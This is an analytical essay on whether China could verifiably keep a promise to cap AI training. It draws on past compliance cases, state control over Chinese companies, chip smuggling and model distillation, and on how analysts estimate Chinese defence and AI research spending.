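The fall in emissions is limited evidence of Beijing's intent, because a government that had secretly sponsored the factories would also have closed them after exposure. Beijing's lack of a motive is a stronger reason to think it didn't sponsor them. It still bears some blame. By its own figures, reported by Hou, China had uncovered fourteen cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, so officials knew that some illegal trade existed but didn't build a system that could measure it. No public evidence shows whether local officials protected the producers. After credible scientists had published evidence to the contrary, the ministry wrongly claimed that large-scale use was impossible. Any officials who believed this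 had trusted their own industry's accounts over independent measurements.

The other parties never formally attributed the emissions to China or penalised it. Some had suggested financial consequences, and Japan warned that it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund if production continued in countries that benefited from it. China later raised its domestic penalties and began planning its own network of monitoring stations. Yang considers long-term enforcement an unresolved problem, and notes that scientists have since detected unexpected emissions of two other controlled gases, HFC-23 and methyl bromide, which have again put China under suspicion.

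### Comparing the promises

The table rates each promise on four factors that might affect whether a government keeps it. Trade has two rows because rulings and purchases worked differently.

| Promise | Precision | Chance of detection | Cost of keeping it | Threat of penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Moderate | Fair for intrusions, poor for their purpose | Moderate | High at first | Fewer detected intrusions, then American charges of breach |
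| Spratly statement, 2015 | Low | Very high | High | Low | Runways, guns and reported missiles |
| WTO rulings | High | High | Varies | Authorised retaliation | Usually some compliance, often late |
| Phase One purchases, 2020 | Very high | Very high | High, and partly outside the government's control | Available but unused | 58 per cent of the target |
| Joint Declaration, 1984 | Moderate | Very high | High in the leaders' eyes | Low | Open breach, on Britain's account |
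| End of CFC production, 2010 | Very high | High but slow | Low for Beijing, apart from policing | Moderate | Illegal production, then a large measured fall |

Visibility alone did not make China keep its promises. Anyone could see what it did in the Spratlys and Hong Kong, but it went ahead because it wanted the results and thought it could bear the consequences. China also missed the Phase One purchase targets, even though they were exact. It came closest to keeping its promises when the central leadership had to give up fairly little and other governments could impose serious consequences for a breach, as with CFC-11 and many WTO rulings. The hacking pledge fits this pattern if the threat of sanctions restrained China in 2015 and mattered less later, though the timing FireEye reported allows other explanations.

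This pattern suggests that China would find it hard to keep a promise to cap AI training, because a cap could be costly and training a model doesn't release a gas that a foreign station can detect, as the one in South Korea detected CFC-11. The CFC-11 case also suggests that Beijing could sign a cap in good faith and still fail to find the companies breaking it, a problem that the usual argument about deception leaves out.

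Six promises are too few to prove that the pattern is real. If each of the four factors is rated high or low, there are 16 possible combinations, and six promises can cover at most six of them, so several different rules would fit the outcomes equally well. The ratings are also matters of judgement, and anyone who makes them already knows how each case ended, so they can easily decide that a broken promise must have been burdensome to keep. Two of the promises were made on the same afternoon, with the same president, summit and state of relations, so they hardly count as independent evidence.

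These cases are famous mostly because something went wrong, so they leave out the many promises China kept without publicity. A fairer test would begin with a complete list of China's commitments over some period. One group of researchers would rate the commitments without knowing the outcomes, and another would measure what China did.

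## What the state's power over Chinese companies means for compliance

Sceptics of an AI agreement infer from the party-state's power over Chinese companies that Beijing could hide forbidden work inside firms that look private. Supporters infer that Beijing could use the same power to make those firms obey a limit faster than Washington could make American firms obey one. Both may be right, but hiding takes less control than enforcing. Beijing needs the help of only one capable developer to hide a forbidden training run, but to enforce a cap it needs every developer to obey, including any that would deceive Beijing as readily as Washington.

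Suppose ten Chinese companies could train a frontier model, and each would follow an instruction from the party with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. At least one would almost certainly follow a secret instruction to cheat, since

1 − 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 100 per cent.

The chance that all ten would follow an instruction to stop is only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent.

With three capable companies instead of ten, the chance that all of them obey rises to 73 per cent. The percentages are invented, and real companies watch one another before deciding. Still, a government with incomplete control over its companies can cheat more easily than it can comply.

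### Party committees and one-per-cent shareholdings

Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate party organisations, and the party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three full members work. The party committee discusses and decides major matters in a state-owned company, while its formal role in a private company is to guide the firm and supervise its obedience to the law. According to official statistics, 73 per cent of private firms had party organisations in 2017, but that figure doesn't show how often they interfere in business decisions. A committee inside an AI company could pass on a secret order to exceed an agreed limit, but its members could also tell Beijing about a breach that the managers were hiding.

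Some state bodies also hold tiny stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021 a company owned by three state entities bought one per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. A stake that small wouldn't normally bring a board seat, so the power comes from the terms of the deal. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has said it needed the arrangement to get Chinese news and video licences. The best-documented cases all involve media content, and no public evidence shows a state director using such a seat to steer AI research.

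### Why ownership is a poor guide

The legal scholars Milhaupt and Zheng argue in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned firms, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. In March 2010 the agency that holds the central government's shares ordered 78 state-owned groups to leave the property business. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had done so, and many of the rest had expanded. The agency supervised more than a hundred groups, some with over a hundred subsidiaries, and managers knew far more about the groups' businesses than the agency did.

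Private owners could find it hard to refuse officials even when the state held no shares in their companies. In 2010 China's economic planning agency summoned the main cooking-oil producers for "interviews" and told them to freeze prices for four months. The agency had no formal power over those prices, but the producers complied. The owner of Rizhao Steel, a growing private company, fought a provincial plan to merge it into a state-owned rival but lost 67 per cent of the company in 2009.

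Milhaupt and Zheng also found that the founder or controller of 95 of the hundred largest private firms, and of eight of the ten largest internet companies, was or had been a member of a party-state body such as a people's congress. These posts carry little formal power, but Milhaupt and Zheng think entrepreneurs take them to show loyalty and gain access to loans, licences and protection. They call the relationship between companies and the state "capture", because companies also use their connections to bend policy in their favour. A well-connected AI developer might therefore be both the easiest for Beijing to instruct and the best placed to persuade officials to exempt it from a limit.

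Most of their cases date from before Xi Jinping tightened party control, so they may understate Beijing's current power over state-owned firms. But their main lesson for an agreement is still that a clause binding only government laboratories, or only companies with state shareholders, would leave out many of the firms that matter.

### Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law

The legal text American sceptics cite most often is Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law. It requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work as the law provides, and to keep any secrets of that work they learn (*PRC National Intelligence Law*, 2017, in one English translation). According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request help from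 organisations and citizens. Article 16 lets their officers enter restricted premises, question people, and read or collect files.

Lawyers disagree about how much the National Intelligence Law requires of companies. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) describes the duties as ill-defined and open-ended. Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in 2024 that it is far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make companies gather or share information. The article has no penalty of its own, and the law punishes people for obstructing intelligence work, which is a narrower offence than declining to help. But Daum also thinks a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services. An American counterintelligence bulletin (NCSC, 2023) warns only that Chinese laws "may" compel the local staff of American firms to assist.

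No published case shows Beijing using Article 7 to make an AI company hide something. This is weak evidence that it hasn't done so, because no independent court reviews the Chinese state's access to company data and no rule makes the state disclose it, according to Cory (2026) in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. The Canadian publication says the law mostly wrote existing practice into statute. If so, repealing Article 7 would reassure foreigners without changing much in practice.

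Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law, which Cory also discusses, could matter more to an inspector. It forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. It is unclear whether this would cover inspectors under an AI agreement, so the agreement would need to settle the question. Otherwise, even a Chinese developer that was complying with the agreement could cite the law to refuse inspectors.

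### Money and military-civil fusion

The state can also steer companies by funding them. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) lists subsidies, state-backed finance, government purchasing and research grants among the ways the state pushes companies towards a chosen technology. State-backed guidance funds also buy stakes in companies. Such funding can give officials strong influence over a firm. In 2011 the private carmaker Geely received subsidies worth more than half its net profit, according to Milhaupt and Zheng. Officials have less influence over companies with their own money, such as DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer that grew with funding from its founder's hedge fund.

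Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military technology, partly by bringing private firms into defence work, and its effect is visible in the armed forces' AI purchasing. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 of the armed forces' AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations, and CSET examined the 338 that had won at least twice. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 reported no state ownership. Those reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions.

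The largest suppliers were still mostly the traditional ones, with state-owned companies or defence-linked institutes making up eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders. An earlier CSET study, reported in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*, had found that 60 per cent of 273 known suppliers of military AI equipment were private, and that most were small and less than ten years old. Neither study can cover secret military contracts, and the later study's ownership figures rely on what companies report about themselves.

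The military's purchasing methods suggest that its power over these firms has limits. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds the military's published requests strikingly specific about sensitive capabilities, probably because it wants to attract commercial bidders. It would have less reason to advertise if it could simply order any company to build what it needed. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes a private hardware company in Shanxi province with defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan, and suggests that traditional suppliers couldn't meet the demand.

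A military's use of a company's model is weaker evidence of the company's cooperation than a contract is. In 2025 Reuters saw a dozen military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a military unit can use one without the company's help. Recorded Future (2025), an American security firm, thinks the Chinese military very likely uses models from Meta and OpenAI too, and nobody infers from this that those companies work for Beijing. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping Chinese military and intelligence operations. That would be much more serious, but the public evidence was mostly references in procurement records.

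### Could Beijing hide forbidden work in a private company?

Hacking offers a closer precedent than these open purchases. In February 2024 someone published internal files from i-Soon, a private Chinese security company. A year later the US Department of Justice charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. Prosecutors said that i-Soon had hacked email accounts on behalf of dozens of offices of China's security and police ministries, charging roughly $10,000 to $75,000 per inbox. They said it had also sometimes stolen data on its own initiative and then looked for a government buyer. No court has tried the defendants, but the leaked files support much of the prosecutors' account.

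The sceptics are right that Chinese agencies give deniable work to private companies. The same case shows the risk of doing so, because the files leaked from a company that was paid to keep secrets. A frontier training run would also be harder to hide than a hacking team, because it needs thousands of chips, a large supply of electricity and staff whom rival companies would like to hire. No public evidence shows Beijing hiding such a run inside a private company, though it has little reason to until an agreement forbids such runs.

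### Could Beijing make companies obey a limit?

The argument that China could quickly enforce an agreement on its companies rests mostly on how it treated its technology companies in 2020 and 2021. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have been the largest share sale in history, and Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised financial regulators in a speech. In April 2021 regulators fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba about $2.8 billion. That summer the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, and within four days the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its main app.

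Didi is also an example of a company disobeying the state. According to press reports at the time, it went ahead with its listing after the regulator suggested postponing it. Officials had for years tolerated the practices they now punished, and they relaxed the campaign from 2022, when economic growth was weak. Beijing can hurt a large company quickly, but it is less certain to keep up the pressure once that gets expensive, and an AI cap would be expensive for as long as it lasted.

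The same regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, now registers AI services, and by the end of 2024 it had registered 302 generative ones. Cory explains that it is both a state agency and a party organ, so outsiders can't tell whether one of its decisions applies a rule or carries out a party instruction. Companies respond when the regulator acts. In July 2026, shortly before rules on humanlike chatbots took effect, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that ByteDance and Alibaba were switching off such products.

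However, companies only have to register services they offer to the Chinese public, and the 2023 rules exempt models they develop without releasing. A cap on training would apply to those models too. The registration system gives Beijing a list of developers and a way to punish them, but it doesn't measure how much compute they use.

An instruction about chips is closer to a limit on AI development. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Some of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. Officials made them give up computing power they wanted. But the officials did this to help Chinese chipmakers, so the case doesn't show that they would do the same to honour a promise to the United States.

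Beijing has also restricted people's travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Wang reports that while the government investigated Meta's purchase of Manus, a company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, it barred Manus's executives from leaving China. It eventually blocked the deal. Control over engineers' movements would help Beijing enforce a cap, but it would also help the government keep potential whistleblowers in the country.

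All these measures targeted things that officials could easily see, such as a share listing, an app or a traveller at an airport. Officials have a worse record when they have to find the offenders first, as with the hidden CFC-11 plants and the companies selling missile parts described in earlier sections. Another example is bitcoin mining, a form of computing that uses many specialised machines and a lot of electricity. China banned it in 2021. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that China's recorded share of the world's mining fell to zero that July and August, then returned to more than 20 per cent in September. They suspected that many miners had kept operating and disguised their location.

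Local governments make enforcement harder. Cory cites research on city branches of the internet regulator, which must promote digital businesses as well as police them and balance the two differently even within one province. A city that had invested heavily in an AI company would have a motive to ignore its violations. Frontier developers, though, would find it much harder than Bitcoin miners did to spread their machines across many small sites. Beijing could probably hold its few largest developers to a cap if its leaders wanted to, but it would be less likely to catch smaller companies that secretly pooled their chips.

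### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them. In December 2025 the Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that used false paperwork to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million of the money to China. Estimates of the total smuggled are very rough. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a central estimate of 140,000.

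The people in these cases are mostly dealers and middlemen, and prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of organising the Texas scheme. There is clearer evidence of the state as a customer. The Decoder's *Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*, a summary of Reuters' research, reports that Chinese military institutions still use Nvidia's restricted A100 chip, which appears in 35 patent filings. They could have bought some of these chips legally before the restrictions began. CSET's study of military requests also found evidence that the armed forces are still looking for American-designed chips.

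The United States imposed its export controls unilaterally, and China has always objected to them. A Chinese company that buys a smuggled chip may be helping someone break American law, but Beijing never promised to stop such purchases. The smuggling therefore doesn't prove that China would cheat on a treaty it had agreed to.

Smuggling still matters to an agreement because an outside count of China's compute would depend on sales records, which omit smuggled chips. If China had promised to declare its chips, the government would also have to find the smuggled ones, and their buyers would have strong reason not to report them.

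### Models copied through their outputs

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often distill their own models, but American companies' terms of use forbid competitors from distilling the companies' models. Dodge and Hochberg write that DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained on Western outputs. They cite no source for this claim, which appears in the part of their article that Claude largely wrote.

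Better evidence has come from the companies that own the models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. But the numbers are specific, and distillation would be an obvious way for a developer short of chips to catch up.

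Anthropic blamed the three companies and offered no evidence that the government had directed them. But in a different case, which Dodge and Hochberg recount, it said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used one of its tools in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Cory describes distillation as a new dimension of China's strategy for acquiring data, but he concedes that public evidence isn't enough to settle whether Chinese companies' expansion abroad serves a deliberate state plan to collect data.

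Using false accounts breaks a contract and may break American law. It doesn't breach any agreement between the governments unless someone can show that the state knowingly supported hacking to steal trade secrets, which the 2015 pledge ruled out. But it suggests that these developers will use deception to get around a rule that keeps them from building a better model, and Beijing would have to police the same developers under a cap.

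### What Washington can compel

American officials have more power over AI developers than the sceptics' contrast implies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls. Dodge and Hochberg, citing Bloomberg, say the letter was vague and Anthropic withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release in response. The company released a new Fable model in September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026). Even so, Anthropic had taken a leading model off the market after one letter, which is about as abrupt as anything the Chinese regulator has done to a chatbot.

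The US government's power over training is much weaker. In 2023 President Biden used a Cold War law on industrial production to order developers to report very large training runs. The order didn't limit the runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government would probably need new legislation to put a treaty cap into effect, and companies could challenge the details in court.

American companies do challenge their government in court. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation in March, although an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order. No Chinese AI company has publicly fought its own military in this way.

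| Power over developers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a public release | Registration before launch; regulators can remove an app within days | No general licence, but export controls worked on Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Limiting training | No public rule, though officials can issue instructions privately | No federal rule; a cap would probably need Congress |
| Access to company data | Broad legal powers and no independent review | Warrants and secret intelligence orders, with judges involved |
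| Keeping staff in the country | Exit bans with little explanation | Mostly limited to people in criminal cases |
| A company's means of resistance | Private lobbying | Lawsuits, lobbying and public refusal |

The national arrangement that American developers most recently accepted is a voluntary White House accord, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

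Dodge and Hochberg's claim that American law would back an AI treaty is therefore a prediction about laws that Congress hasn't passed. Until it passes them, Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask how Washington would stop an American company from exceeding a cap. They would at least be more likely to hear about an American violation than Washington would be to hear about a Chinese one, because American engineers can resign and talk to reporters, and American companies can publicly sue their government.

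## What official Chinese spending figures can and cannot show

If American inspectors could not enter Chinese laboratories, Washington might still hope to learn something from the Chinese government's reported spending. Those reports would be nearly useless if, as Sean Durns charges, the Communist Party lies about key economic statistics. His charge can be partly tested, because economists and defence analysts have long compared official Chinese figures with evidence that is harder for officials to falsify. They have found some official figures too high and others too low.

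The most closely studied figure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Local governments collect the underlying data, and because Beijing rewards them for meeting growth targets, they have a reason to inflate it. The National Bureau of Statistics has therefore cut the local totals by an average of about 5 per cent of GDP since the mid-2000s. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested these corrections against local indicators that are harder to manipulate, such as tax receipts. It found that the corrections were about right until 2008 but too small afterwards, and that growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than reported. Compounded over eight years, an error of that size would make the 2016 economy about 12 per cent smaller than the official figure. By contrast, *China's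 GDP Growth May Be Understated* (Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, 2017) found no sign that the official growth rate was too high. It used satellite measurements of light at night, which Chinese officials do not control, to decide how much weight to give indicators such as electricity use and bank lending.

If Chen and colleagues are right, local officials misled Beijing before they misled anyone abroad, and the statistics bureau tried to correct their figures with less and less success. This resembles the case of the hidden CFC-11 factories more than a central plan to deceive foreigners.

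### What the defence budget leaves out

The Chinese government proposed a 2026 defence budget of about 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion), according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*. Foreign analysts generally think it spends more. In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon described a "broad consensus" that the announced budget omits some defence spending, as quoted in Air Force Times' *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025).

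The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent body in Sweden, publishes one of the most widely used alternatives to the official figures. SIPRI (2026) estimates that China's military spending was $336 billion in 2025, about 36 per cent more than the official budget of roughly $246.5 billion. Nan Tian and Fei Su explained the method in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (2021). They added the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary force), the coast guard, payments to demobilised and retired soldiers, and military research and construction paid for outside the defence budget. Several of these items appear in published Chinese accounts under other headings.

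The Pentagon estimates that China's real military spending exceeds its official budget by 32 to 63 per cent, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. That would put spending in 2024 at between $305 billion and $377 billion. The Pentagon's previous report had put the excess at 40 to 90 per cent, as The Heritage Foundation's *China’s Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think* notes, and in 2002 the Pentagon thought that real spending might be four times the announced figure. CSIS suggests that the official figures may have become more accurate. The unreported amount may still have grown in dollars, since the budget is many times larger than it was in 2002.

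All governments keep some defence spending outside the defence budget. In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs pays for veterans' health care and the Department of Homeland Security pays for the Coast Guard. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) counts similar items for China and the United States, and finds that money outside the official budget made up about 30 per cent of Chinese defence spending and 31 to 36 per cent of American. On that count, American spending in 2024 was about $1.3 trillion, compared with a Department of Defense budget of $825 billion. Few people would accuse Washington of hiding the difference, but the missing American items are easier to add because Washington publishes much more detail than Beijing does.

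They also found comparisons that counted spending for China but left out similar spending for the United States. A 2020 study by Frederico Bartels of the Heritage Foundation removed research and development from the American budget but added military research to the Chinese total before comparing the two. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2023 would have required officials to count China's spending on military-civil fusion without counting any American equivalent.

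The Free Press Journal's *China Announces 7% Hike In Defence Budget Amidst World Chaos* reports that the Chinese government maintains its defence spending is modest as a share of GDP, per citizen and per member of the armed forces. The GDP claim, at least, holds even on SIPRI's higher estimate, which puts China's spending at 1.7 per cent of GDP, compared with 3.1 per cent for the United States. But China's economy is so large that a modest share of it still buys a lot of weapons. SIPRI estimates that Chinese military spending has risen for 31 years in a row and grew by 62 per cent in real terms between 2016 and 2025.

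### How $232 billion becomes $700 billion

The highest estimates depend heavily on how analysts convert yuan into dollars. In 2024 Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative Washington think tank, estimated China's 2022 defence spending at $711 billion, about three times the official figure and almost as much as the American defence budget. She added items that the budget omits and adjusted for many things costing less in China. Senator Dan Sullivan had already put the figure at about $700 billion in September 2023.

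Adjusting for prices is sound because a dollar exchanged for yuan at the market rate buys more meals, uniforms and hours of work in China than it would in the United States. The market rate therefore understates what the Chinese military can buy. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity, an exchange rate at which the same goods cost the same in both countries. But the right rate varies greatly with what the military is buying. The table applies several of the rates that Fravel and colleagues discuss to the same sum.

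| Exchange rate | Yuan per dollar | Value of 100 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Market rate, 2017 | 6.8 | $14.7 billion |
| Parity for the whole economy, 2017 | 4.2 | $23.8 billion |
| Parity for machinery and equipment, 2017 | 9.3 | $10.8 billion |
| Parity for military pay, as Peter Robertson calculated it in 2019 | 1.2 | $83.3 billion |
| Parity for military pay, from sergeants' wages in 2024 | 2.7 | $37.0 billion |

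The two rates for pay show how much the method matters. Robertson built his from indirect measures, such as the share of wages in GDP. Fravel and colleagues looked up actual salaries instead. An American sergeant new to the rank earns about $2,730 a month and a Chinese one about 7,300 yuan, which gives

7,300 / 2,730 ≈ 2.7 yuan per dollar.

Their rate for pay values Chinese personnel at less than half of what Robertson's does.

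For some equipment, correcting for local prices lowers the estimate of Chinese spending. The World Bank's surveys have consistently found that machinery costs more in China than the market exchange rate implies, because of trade barriers, imported components and the expense of learning to make new products. Analysts who apply the whole-economy rate to fighter aircraft and submarines therefore overstate the part of the budget that buys the most advanced weapons. But the surveys cover mostly civilian machinery. A Chinese shipyard that builds warships next to merchant ships may well have lower costs than they suggest, so a rate based on them could make Chinese spending look too small.

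Using separate rates for pay, operations and equipment, Fravel and colleagues arrived at $471 billion for 2024, or 36 per cent of comparable American spending. The official budget was 1.67 trillion yuan, worth $232 billion at the market rate. Their figures allow a rough division of the gap. If items outside the budget make up 30 per cent of the total in yuan, then the total is

1.67 / 0.70 ≈ 2.39 trillion yuan,

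which is about $331 billion at the market rate. The omitted items therefore account for roughly $100 billion of the gap, and the adjustment for prices accounts for the other $140 billion. For the same year, SIPRI estimated $313.7 billion and the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London $325 billion, according to an earlier version of the guide from CSIS. So researchers whose headline figures differ by about $150 billion roughly agree on how many yuan China spent.

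| Estimate | Year | Amount | What it adds | How it treats prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 2026 | $277 billion | Nothing | Market rate |
| SIPRI | 2025 | $336 billion | Paramilitary police, coast guard, former soldiers, outside research and construction | Market rate |
| Pentagon | 2024 | 32 to 63 per cent above the budget | Defence spending outside the budget, such as research | Gives a percentage, so no conversion is needed |
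| AEI | 2022 | $711 billion | Items the budget omits | Adjusts for lower Chinese prices |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | $471 billion | The same categories for both countries | Separate rates for pay, operations and equipment |

Only the additions bear on whether Beijing is honest. A government does not mislead anyone by paying its soldiers less than Americans earn, or by reporting its budget in its own currency. The price adjustment matters to military planners who want to know what the money buys. Fravel and colleagues repeated their calculation with newer World Bank data in *China's Defense Spending* (War on the Rocks, 2024) and still considered the $700 billion figure a distraction. They also argue that if China spent as much as the United States, it would have more and better ships and aircraft than it does. This argument is weaker than their work on prices, because countries build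 up their armed forces over decades and China's heavy spending is fairly recent.

Beaver (2024) points out in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* that American analysts had the same difficulties with the Soviet Union. Soviet official figures were so implausible that the CIA counted the weapons and troops it could observe and worked out what they would have cost. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of that cost in roubles because it had concluded that Soviet factories were much less efficient than it had assumed, so the same weapons had cost more to build.

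Chinese defence figures therefore give sceptics modest support. The budget is incomplete, the government has not corrected it, and the omissions make China look less heavily armed than it is. But the announced figure is of the right order of magnitude, and outsiders can estimate most of what is missing. They rely largely on public documents, so they could easily overlook a programme that does not appear in any.

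### The $70 billion rumour

China's published accounts don't list AI research separately, and in the late 2010s people used much less careful figures instead. On 26 July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, an American Air Force general, told a breakfast meeting that China had spent $12 billion on "artificial intelligence systems" in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Spending would have had to grow by about 80 per cent a year for three years to reach $70 billion. She did not publish her method, and MIT Technology Review later called the source of the number "something of a mystery".

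Jamieson did not say that the money was for research or that the government would provide it, but other people assumed so. In July 2019 an opinion article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in the 2020 fiscal year. The first figure was a forecast of all spending on AI systems in China, while the second was the research budget of a single US department. South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* reports that in November 2019 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel advising the US government, declared that China was investing more in AI than the United States.

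Announcements by Chinese cities caused similar confusion. In 2018 Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, announced an AI fund worth about $15 billion, and American commentators said their own government's spending on AI research compared poorly with it. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the US government, examined the comparison in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020). It found that the Tianjin figure did not appear to be annual, limited to research, from the central government or already paid out. The fund also seemed to be mostly for robotics, with 30 per cent reserved for "smart" manufacturing.

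Shanghai announced a fund of about the same size. Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security said that Shanghai was spending $15 billion on AI over ten years, while the Pentagon's research agency DARPA was spending $2 billion over five. According to an article on CSET's website, he warned that a provincial government might outspend Washington. Shanghai's AI fund opened in August 2019 with a tenth of its target. If Allen meant that fund, it had enough money to spend $150 million a year for ten years, less than half of DARPA's $400 million a year by his figures. The fund could have raised more later, but the comparison counted its full target as money already available.

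### How CSET estimated spending on AI research

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (December 2019), the CSET researchers Acharya and Arnold estimated what the Chinese government had actually spent on AI research and development. They began with the finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which combine central and local spending. These list 832.7 billion yuan for science and technology, including 64.9 billion for basic research, 175.7 billion for applied research and 196.0 billion for experimental development, which turns findings into new products and processes. None of these lines shows how much went to AI, so Acharya and Arnold used one well-documented programme to estimate AI's share of basic research and another to estimate its share of the rest.

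For basic research, Acharya and Arnold used the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder. They searched a database of its grants for terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "support vector machine". The search found 1,268 grants that started in 2018, worth $118 million, or 3.1 per cent of the money the database recorded. In the foundation's own statistics, AI received 1.2 per cent of the funding in its main programme, and AI and automation together 3.2 per cent. They therefore used a range of 1 to 3 per cent. As a check, they found AI terms in 3.2 per cent of academic articles published in China that year.

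Applied research was harder to measure. They read 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programs, which the government uses to seek solutions to particular practical problems. The calls described 594 sub-projects. A generous test required only a word such as "smart", "robot" or "autonomous" in the description of the sub-project or its parent programme, and 85 passed. A strict test required an explicit mention of AI, intelligent systems or an AI method, and 22 passed. Searches for particular techniques, such as neural networks, found nothing because the descriptions were too general, so even the strict test relied on broad words like "intelligent".

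The calls gave no budget for individual sub-projects. Acharya and Arnold assumed that the sub-projects in each programme shared its money equally, which put AI's share at 3 per cent on the strict test and 13 per cent on the generous one. They lowered the upper figure to 10 per cent, because many of the generous matches involved building robots or infrastructure and perhaps little work on AI itself. The calculation for civilian research, in billions of yuan, is then

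low: 64.9 × 1% + 371.8 × 3% ≈ 11.8

high: 64.9 × 3% + 371.8 × 10% ≈ 39.1

At the exchange rate they used, 6.9 yuan to the dollar, this comes to between $1.7 billion and $5.7 billion.

Applied research and development supplies about 95 per cent of either total, so the estimate depends mostly on the key programmes. Acharya and Arnold read calls covering 13.6 billion yuan of planned spending, less than 4 per cent of the 371.8 billion that the calls had to represent. The calls dated from October 2018 to August 2019, so they had to assume that these plans resembled actual spending in 2018. They counted each sub-project as entirely AI or not AI at all. They also assumed that research paid for in other ways, including by local governments, had the same share of AI as the key programmes. Each percentage point of error in the AI share changes the estimate by about $540 million.

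The defence figure is rougher still. The ministry's total included 308.8 billion yuan that it did not assign to any line. Following earlier scholars, Acharya and Arnold supposed that some of this was military. For an upper limit they supposed that all of it was, which they thought very unlikely. They took 60 per cent of it as research and development, based on a study of 2011 spending, and assumed that AI's share was no higher than in civilian research:

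308.8 × 60% × 10% ≈ 18.5 billion yuan,

or $2.7 billion. They had no direct evidence of how the Chinese military divided its research money.

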